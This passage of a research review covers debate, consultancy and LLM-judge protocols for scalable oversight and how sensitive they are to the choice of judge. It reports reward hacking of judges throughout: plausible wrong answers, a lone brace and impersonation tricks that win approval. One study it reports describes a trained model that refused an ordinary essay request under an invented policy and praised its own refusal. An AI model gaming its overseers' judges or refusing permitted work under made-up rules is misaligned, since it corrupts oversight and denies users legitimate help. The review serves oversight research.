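The team used 28 questions, chosen because the solver often failed them. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean).

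| Change to the protocol | Programming | Grid puzzles | Lean proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone | accuracy fell as the score rose | accuracy rose by about 20 points | some judge hacking |
| Adding a critique | repaired the damage | little hacking to repair | reduced the damage |
| Adding a rebuttal as well | further gain | gain | accuracy fell |

Accuracy fell on the programming problems, so the judge must have tended to score incorrect programs above correct ones. The simple model leaves out this negative relation between quality and error. The same judge helped on the grid puzzles, so a team that had tested only on those would have seen no reason to worry about judge hacking.

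Extra text alone does not explain debate's gains on programming and grid puzzles. When Arcadia Alignment gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used, debate still did better on both. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

Selecting the most effective rebuttals added as little as selecting the most effective critiques. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that an untrained critic did not help. One possible reason is that ten or twenty draws put little pressure on the solver, while thousands of training steps let it learn what a fixed critic misses. The calculation also averages the judge's score over many critiques of the same solution, even when nobody selects among them. This removes noise that a single critique in a training run would leave in. A follow-up analysis posted with the study attributes a large part of the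 benefit to this averaging.

One of the study's examples suggests that a critique can win without being accurate. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a map. The critic tested the formula on a centre joined to two outer points, with the walker starting at the centre, and said that the formula gave 6 when the correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first outer point and then four more on average to reach the second. The critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge put the program's chance of being correct at zero despite the error in the critique. A false counterexample might be just as persuasive against a correct program.

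Best-of-N also misses some forms of judge hacking because it selects among answers to one question at a time, so nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. The impersonation trick that spread through almost all of Kenton and colleagues' baseline solutions could hardly have emerged this way. Best-of-N can still identify protocols that are poor candidates for training, but one that passes may fail once training begins.

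### Exploits that fool other judges

Whether a second judge can expose the inflation depends on r, and experiments on different kinds of exploits give very different answers.

An early comparison by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, was encouraging for debate. They trained models to debate about stories that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters trained, but training consultants brought no such gain. The researchers then had GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judge the same models. Across stages of training, the models' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned tricks that suited the first judge.

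The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence of the size of the inflation. In the model above, a second judge that gives s/2 + r·s/2 correlates perfectly with the first judge's s, whatever the value of r. Both judges also came from OpenAI, and the debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, which any judge who can't see the story is likely to reward.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a held-out judge can fail completely. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used the small judges to train other models and had the large model evaluate the results.

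Models trained on the direct judges earned nearly perfect rewards from them, but their scores from the large model eventually fell, which revealed the hacking. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, so the hacking became clear only when Liu and colleagues read the answers. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented policy that banned exactly that request and added a note praising its own refusal.

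These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model. The trained model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The trick therefore went undetected even with a different benchmark, judge and scoring format.

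Two details limit how far this result generalises. Models trained from two other starting points with the same reasoning judges scored lower on the benchmark. The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's written reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the large model no longer gave the hacked answers high scores. Shared training therefore seems to have given the small and large judges shared weaknesses, though it can't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled too.

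Ordinary agreement between judges did not predict whether the large model would detect hacking. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, the best direct judge scored 87.8 and the smaller reasoning judge 85.9, yet the large model detected hacking only in models trained on the direct judge. This matters for Kenton and colleagues' proposal to use a stronger held-out judge in place of ground truth on tasks without clear answers, because the large model had exactly that role in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

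### Plausible errors and judge-specific tricks

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that even ordinary wrong answers that fool one judge can fool others. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. It then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning.

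Other judges then assessed the same answers. Because accuracy hardly changed, the rise in accepted wrong answers is almost pure judge error. Dividing each judge's rise by the training judge's rise gives a rough estimate of r:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise relative to the training judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.97 |
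| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |

A larger judge from the same family offered little protection, and the Llama judge offered the most. The estimate for Gemma is probably too low, because Gemma already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers and its acceptance rate could rise only a little further.

Requiring the Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges to all approve an answer did not solve the problem. This panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after, and the average after training over three runs was 65%. When Zhou used such a panel as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in that training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

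Zhou also derives a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. If a is the solver's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

approval − a = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

When accuracy is 20%, approval can exceed it by at most 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. This bound follows from arithmetic, because approval can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It shows how much inflation is possible but not whether a model will hack its judge. The judge can also be badly fooled when the gap is small. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

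The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before considering the model's. The judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%. But this judge could already solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. On programming problems, the same rule made a weak judge worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks the judge can't solve, where this remedy is least likely to help.

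Transfer is weaker in some other experiments. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against several judges on the same kind of mathematics problems, then gave the wrong answers that had fooled those judges to a Llama judge not used in those runs. The Llama judge was hardly fooled by answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge. On answers that had fooled two stronger Qwen judges, it made between 7% and 36% of the possible additional errors. A stronger training judge may filter out crude mistakes and leave those that other judges also miss.

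Some exploits work on nearly only one judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested worthless answers such as a single opening brace. One small judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. Another judge almost never accepted any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer. A different judge would expose most of these tricks immediately.

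Which of these exploits a model learns also depends on how often it already produces each one. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model produced each kind of answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. If a model makes 256 attempts in each training step, gives one kind of answer in 2% of them, and the judge accepts 60% of those, about three attempts earn a reward. A kind that appears in only 0.5% of attempts earns about one reward, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest product. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues had planted these answers in the models' earlier training to make them common enough to study, so the result is better evidence of which exploit comes first than of how often hacking would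 arise naturally.

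## Whether a protocol works with a different judge

How well a protocol works can depend on the judge, even when no model has trained against that judge. A team that develops a protocol with one judge tends to keep the parts that correct that judge's mistakes. Another judge may make different mistakes, or may do well enough without the protocol.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested proposer-critic debate with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The proposer solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the critic chooses whether to agree with the solution. Both then argue their case, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution alone. Neither condition hides anything from the judge.

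The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The table gives the gain from debate in points (hundredths of macro-F1). It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, as opposed to summarising what the debaters had written:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
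| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not significant. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a gain of more than 3 to 5 points, so a small benefit remains possible. In the other three pairings, debate mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

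### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if two conditions hold:

- The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
- The judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. If the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge has to work out what the program does with an empty list, not just note that the two sides disagree.

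A more obvious explanation failed. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues then gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. The solutions, critiques and rebuttals were the same, but debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score with debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. When the stronger judge also had a simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

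This is the clearest evidence that the 14-point gain is specific to one combination of debater and judge. A team that expected the same gain with the new judge would have overestimated it by a factor of four. The result isn't evidence against using debate with weak judges, because the stronger judge was as capable as the debaters and had less need of a critic.

Elasky and colleagues tried a similar swap in the weakest pairing but discarded the results because the replacement judge, Qwen3.5-4B, got stuck repeating itself too often.

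### How far five pairings can support the conditions

A rule that explains which pairings gain from debate can also overfit. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a quantity that ranked the pairings at random would have a 1 in 10 chance of putting the three successful ones on top. Elasky and colleagues considered at least three such quantities: the judge's raw ability, the debater's advantage at checking over solving, and the critic's advantage over the judge. If all three were irrelevant and independent of each other, there would be a 27% chance that at least one separated the pairings perfectly. They acknowledge this problem and call their explanation a hypothesis. They also can't fully separate that explanation from general differences in ability between the models.

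The requirement that the critic score higher than the judge is better supported than this calculation suggests, because it nearly follows from arithmetic. A judge that simply copied the critic would gain exactly the difference between their scores, and in the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. The requirement is therefore likely to hold elsewhere, but a gain need not reflect any improvement in the judge's reasoning.

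The evidence that the judge must check the critic's claims is weaker. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge seldom checked, but the critic was also no better than the judge, so copying the critic would have produced roughly no gain. To show that checking matters, researchers would need a pairing in which the critic is clearly better but the judge doesn't check. The checking rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they provide little evidence about what the judges did when they were wrong.

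In June 2026, the same team added mathematics to the evidence. It had left the subject out at first because the final answer and the reasoning could come apart in pilot debates. In one, the critic accepted a crucial step without checking it, yet the final number was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report these macro-F1 scores on three sets of difficult problems:

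| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Full consultancy | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

They count the first two rows as successes for debate, which makes five successes among eight combinations of pairing and subject. The gpt-oss pairing had gained nothing on code, and its apparent gain on mathematics only reversed a loss. The proposer's one-sided defence had lowered the judge's score by about 7 points, and adding the critic brought it back to the level the judge reached when it saw only the solution. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, only the larger Qwen pairing gained from debate on mathematics.

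The explanation also changed with the new data. In the June account, the judge must also be above a level of ability that depends on the subject. This may well be true, but a threshold that can differ for every subject can fit almost any new result. To test the rule properly, the team would have to measure the critic and the judge separately on a new task and predict whether debate will help before running the debates.

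The update also casts doubt on how much the judges check. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The other two pairings in the comparison showed smaller drops. Critics presumably make most of their mistakes on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall even if the judge did check. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although the prompt told them to verify the solution.

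### Judges from another model family

In every pairing, the debater and the judge came from the same model family, so they may overlook the same errors. Suppose a judge and a critic each miss 30% of wrong solutions. If they miss the same ones, the critic catches nothing the judge missed, but if their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9% of wrong solutions. A judge that can recognise a valid objection then gains a lot from a critic no better than itself. The critic may therefore need to be better than the judge only when the two models' errors overlap heavily.

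A judge from another family might also find the critic's reasoning harder to follow, which would reduce the benefit. Elasky and colleagues expect shared blind spots to matter more, and in June they said they would test mixed pairings.

Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) combined different model judges into juries that decided by majority vote, and the juries were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. So in the example above, the share of wrong solutions that escape both models would probably be between 9% and 30%. Yang and colleagues also found that a different model came first on each of three sets of paired answers, so the ranking of judges depends on the task too.

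### Two protocols that change places

Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between protocols. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a cooperative protocol in which two models that disagree about a question look for the exact point that causes their disagreement. Either model may adopt the other's answer, which debate doesn't allow. The judge then sees the whole discussion.

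The questions came from three expert-level benchmarks, and exactly one of the two models had the right answer at the start. Judges averaged 62.1% with the cooperative protocol and 49.2% with debate. Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge's strength for one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The cooperative protocol was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger groups. A team would therefore choose a different protocol depending on the judge it used.

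Jiang and colleagues describe the cooperative protocol as largely insensitive to the judge, but this is because the judge contributes almost nothing. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of discussions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers examined. A protocol in which the judge almost never overrules the models will work about equally well with any judge. It also offers little protection if the models agree on a wrong answer, and the study assumes that the models are trying to be honest.

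### People and models as judges

Most researchers who use a model as the judge hope to learn something about human supervisors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by showing people and models debates from the same collection.

The experiment covered ten scientific or technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. They had the same material as the debaters, but the debaters were meant to be more capable than the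 judges.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

A team that used GPT-5.2 in place of human judges would conclude that the protocol works. With Claude Sonnet 4, the team would probably discard a protocol that helps people, although Sonnet's drop in accuracy is not statistically significant. With Gemma, the team would have strong evidence that debate does harm.

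However, the title's contrast between humans and models is too sweeping. Debate reduced people's errors by 28%, from 58.7% of answers to 42.4%, and GPT-5.2's by 37%, but it increased Sonnet's by 43%. By this measure, the two models differ more from each other than GPT-5.2 does from people. The results are a reason to distrust any single model as a substitute for people, but they don't show that models in general respond differently from people.

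Part of the difference comes from the information the judges already had. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had little to learn from debate and started with more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. This would explain why both people and models gained from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where neither had seen the story.

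Carro and colleagues also suggest that Sonnet may be too close in ability to the debaters, and Gemma too weak to follow them. They call this interpretation tentative, and five pairings are too few to establish it. GPT-5.2 gained even though it is also close to the debaters in ability.

To put the models on a more equal footing with people, Carro and colleagues instructed them to start from an assigned belief about the topic, which was correct half the time. This lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points from debate, GPT-4o gained 7, GPT-5.2 gained 1, and Sonnet lost 1.5. The one model that had gained without these instructions did not gain significantly with them. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so the results may reflect how each model balances conflicting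 instructions as much as how arguments change its beliefs.

Human and model judges also differed when they voted in groups. When groups of people voted after a debate, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With three copies of Sonnet, the same procedure raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, which was not a significant change. Copies of one model add little to a vote because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, errors in the same judge's repeated answers had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one dataset.

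### Limits of the human result

The human result is less certain than the 16-point gain suggests. People started at 41.3% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so ignoring the debate and guessing afterwards would have raised their accuracy by nearly 9 points on average. The percentages imply about 90 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

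The starting point also affects the comparison with consultancy. Before anyone had read an argument, the consultancy group scored 51.3%, 10 points above the debate group. It ended at 48.8%, about 9 points below the debate group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues have good evidence that people improved after reading debates, but weaker evidence that debate was better than consultancy.

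The evidence is also limited because the debates covered only ten topics. Each model judged about 200 debates, made from 100 pairs of statements, each in two orders. If judgments within a topic have a correlation of just 0.1, those 200 judgments carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. GPT-5.2's p-value of .044 comes from a test that treats the judgments as independent, so the evidence for its gain is weaker than it looks.

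Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to a different question. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic. Its accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, close to the result for the original question, but the rise was not significant. Even a clear result would not have shown that the benefit extends beyond the study's ten topics. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, and the questions depend on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

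### Trained judges and newer models

The judge can also overfit. Developers often train a judge model on answers from the models available at the time, then use it on answers from later models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges perform on answers from newer models.

They trained three models as judges, using up to three training methods. Each example contained a question with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. It earned credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the answers into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. They then defined several measures, each a difference between two accuracies:

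- *Future-proofing* takes a judge trained on weaker models' answers and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on stronger models' answers.
- *Refresh advantage* is the gain on stronger models' answers from training the judge on such answers instead of weaker ones.
- *Backward compatibility* is the corresponding difference on weaker models' answers. It is negative if a judge trained on stronger answers does worse there than a judge trained on weaker ones.
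- *Question generalisation* is the judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on new answers to questions from its training.

The ranges below, in percentage points, cover all the judges and training methods. The mathematics questions are at olympiad level, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of mostly factual knowledge:

| Measure | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future-proofing | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
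| Refresh advantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Question generalisation | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, but this drop alone is poor evidence that the judges had overfitted to weaker models. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot. Without any training as judges, the same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the mathematics questions, an average of 3.5. The trained judges lost 3.6 on average.

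The refresh advantage is better evidence, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on stronger models' answers helped in every case, though sometimes only slightly. The retrained judges did only slightly worse on weaker models' answers, so they can usually replace the old ones.

Singh and colleagues also gave existing judges some extra training on stronger models' answers. They describe this as a more balanced way to adapt, but their raw scores are less favourable. On stronger models' answers to mathematics questions, the extra training raised one judge's accuracy by 3.3 points and another's by 0.7, and made no difference to the third. All three remained about 4 points below judges trained on stronger models' answers from the start.

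Accuracy fell most on unseen questions, even though they came from the same dataset as the training questions. Before training, the models scored almost the same on both sets, so difficulty explains little of the drop. The most accurate judge scored 81.3% on training questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. Before training it scored about 38% on both, so roughly three quarters of its improvement carried over to new questions. A team that tested this judge only on familiar questions would overstate its accuracy by 10 points, even if all the answers were new.

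## Choices of prompt, baseline, metric and question

Two teams can test the same protocol on the same models and reach different conclusions because they made different routine decisions. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In May, with a third colleague, they reported significant gains from debate in three of five pairings. Between the two reports, they changed the models, the datasets, the metric and their main form of debate. They had a sensible reason for each change, and outsiders can examine the changes only because the researchers also published their failures.

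### Prompts

Wells and colleagues say they were partly aiming for a positive result in their experiment on debate training and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Before training, they ran trial debates and revised the prompts to make the models behave sensibly and the solver's reward track its accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, so the key influenced the prompts even though the training never used it.

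Tuning prompts more for debate than for consultancy favours debate in two ways. A team that tries more prompts for debate is more likely to get a lucky score, though a fresh set of questions would remove that part of the lead. The extra tuning can also make a real improvement to debate that consultancy might have gained from the same effort. If two protocols are equally good and careful prompting would add 5 points to either, giving it only to debate will put debate 5 points ahead, even on fresh questions.

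Elasky and colleagues measured how much the judge's prompt mattered. Four clauses in their original prompt told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. While reading debates from the larger Qwen pairing, they noticed that the judge sometimes invented a faulty counterexample and overruled two debaters who were both right. They suspected the clauses were the cause, so they removed all four and ran the judge again on the same transcripts.

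The change helped consultancy instead, raising the judge's macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774. The score with debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847, so debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original clauses had apparently made the judge too likely to reject correct solutions when only the proposer argued. This was a real effect of the wording, so the 14-point lead would probably have appeared on new programming problems too.

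Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the estimate robust to the prompt, but two prompts are too few to show that. On the gpt-oss pairing, the simpler prompt lowered the judge's score in every format, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form. Debate made no significant difference on that pairing with either prompt. The researchers did not repeat the test on the two logic pairings, so the gains there, of 14.0 and 15.7 points, depend on a single prompt.

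A reader asked Elasky and colleagues how they had arrived at their prompts, and they replied that they had limited their revisions to avoid overfitting. That was a sensible precaution, but readers would learn more from a count of the revisions for each protocol.

### Prompts and rules of the game

Wells and colleagues distinguish the debaters' prompts and starting weights, which determine how the models behave when training begins, from the rules of the game, which determine which behaviour training rewards. The rules include the order of turns, what each player can see and the criteria for the verdict. This distinction helps to decide which of these choices matter most, because the effect of the starting point may disappear with enough training, while the rules apply at every step.

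Wells and colleagues' own critic illustrates this, as it often harshly condemns correct solutions. They blame the rules that reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution and that let it speak last. A politer prompt might delay the harsh behaviour, but training will probably bring it back as long as it earns reward. They suggest changing the rules, for example by penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or by having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

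They offer the distinction as a loose way of thinking and have not tested it. They also expect prompts to matter in small experiments, where training may stop long before the prompts' effect fades, and different prompts could lead training towards different final behaviour.

The judge's prompt should be treated as part of the rules, because the judge stays fixed during training and its instructions affect every reward. The four clauses that Elasky and colleagues removed were therefore the kind of instruction whose effect would last through training. In experiments without training, such as theirs, there is also nothing to remove the effect of the debaters' prompts.

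### The consultant who must defend a wrong answer

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on people's approval of its answers. In most debate experiments, researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time in both debate and consultancy. This makes the two protocols easy to compare.

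Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time, even if the model would have given the right answer nearly every time when free to choose. Debate's advantage over consultancy in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about whether debate would beat a consultant who could choose which answer to defend.

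In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its answer. Training rewards the model for convincing the judge, and afterwards the protocol adopts whichever answer the model picks. Roger argues that if the right answer is easier to defend, even a model inclined to mislead people will learn to defend it, because that earns more reward.

Suppose that, on one question, the judge accepts an argument for the right answer 80% of the time and an argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. With random assignment, the judge is right (80 + 40)/2 = 60% of the time. A fully trained open consultant always picks the right answer, so open consultancy is right 100% of the time. If the two acceptance rates are swapped, random assignment is right 40% of the time and open consultancy 0%. If the argument for the right answer has the higher acceptance rate on 80% of questions,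 random assignment is right 56% of the time overall and open consultancy 80%.

Open consultancy therefore does better when the truth is usually more convincing, and worse when it usually isn't. A commenter on Roger's post argued that the second case is what matters for scalable oversight. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational, or an equally plausible one that it is irrational, if they heard only one of them. A debate judge can compare the two. Another defence of random assignment in the same discussion was that supervisors would probably focus on cases where the model errs, which would bring the share of wrong answers back towards half.

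Roger also predicted, with 70% probability, that open consultancy with reinforcement learning would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories. The baseline that Elasky and colleagues call open consultancy cannot test this, because their consultant was not trained to persuade the judge. The consultant does defend its own solution, which removes the handicap of having to defend an answer that contradicts its own.

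Even so, the size of their gains depends on what the consultant is allowed to say. On mathematics, debate with the larger Qwen pairing scored 15.5 points above consultancy but only 4.9 points above showing the judge the solution with no defence. On code, it scored 14.1 points above consultancy and 17.2 points above the solution with no defence. Elasky and colleagues also checked whether debate scored higher only because it used two speakers. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second independent consultant made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score with the smaller one, so extra one-sided argument does not explain debate's gain.

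### Measuring the incentive to be truthful

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that researchers should stop comparing protocols by the judge's accuracy. It describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score above 90% on these problems while providing no oversight.

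They propose to measure how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. A protocol that rewards the AI equally for arguing for either answer has an ASD of 0.

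In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the AI under test, so p_false is always 1 − p_true. In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations and can both be high, which is why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the earlier comparisons between debate and consultancy incorrect. In the example, a judge who hears a randomly assigned consultant gives the right answer an average probability of (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. If a debate judge also gives it 0.6, the ASD is log 0.6 − log 0.4 = 0.41. Debate provides the stronger incentive even though the judges look equally accurate.

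However, the logarithm creates this difference. If the AI's reward is simply the judge's probability, the advantage of telling the truth is 0.2 in both protocols (0.8 − 0.6 and 0.6 − 0.4). In general, with random assignment,

average probability of the right answer = ½ + ½(p_true − p_false)

and the same equation holds for debate. Earlier researchers who compared the two protocols by accuracy were therefore measuring the incentive under this simpler reward, so "incorrect" is too strong. The objection has more force when the consultant can choose its side, because accuracy then depends on how honest current models happen to be. In a discussion of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, one commenter made a similar point: the accuracy of a judge who trusts an honest consultant is just the consultant's own accuracy at answering questions.

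The ASD also allows a comparison with a judge who gets no help. In a small experiment on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues obtained these scores, using a variant of the formula without logarithms:

| Protocol | ASD |
| --- | --- |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge without help | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

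Debate scores about four times as high as consultancy but only 11 to 15% higher than the judge alone. Reporting only the comparison with consultancy would make debate look far more useful than it is.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking the consultant questions exposes the judge to manipulation. The prompts may also be part of the reason. The researchers told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, but used a different prompt for both the debaters and the models making a single argument. The method also assumes that models can imitate a deceptive AI when told to.

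### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because their proposers were right in 55 to 78% of cases, so accuracy would reward a judge for simply agreeing. In one of their settings, a judge that accepted every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They calculate F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions, then average the two:

F1 = 2·hits / (2·hits + false alarms + misses)

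When the goal is to detect incorrect solutions, a hit is an incorrect solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one it rejects, and a miss is an incorrect one it accepts.

A commenter on the team's post about the work, who had taken part in earlier debate research, objected that this metric favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split. If half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, one accepting 50% of solutions and the other 90%, the first gets the higher score. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so debate could appear better for this reason alone. The commenter gave the two scores as 0.50 and 0.18. The second should be about 0.40, so the bias exists but is much smaller than the commenter suggested.

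Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and checked how much of their result it could explain. If a share b of solutions is correct and a judge accepts a share p at random, its expected macro-F1 is approximately

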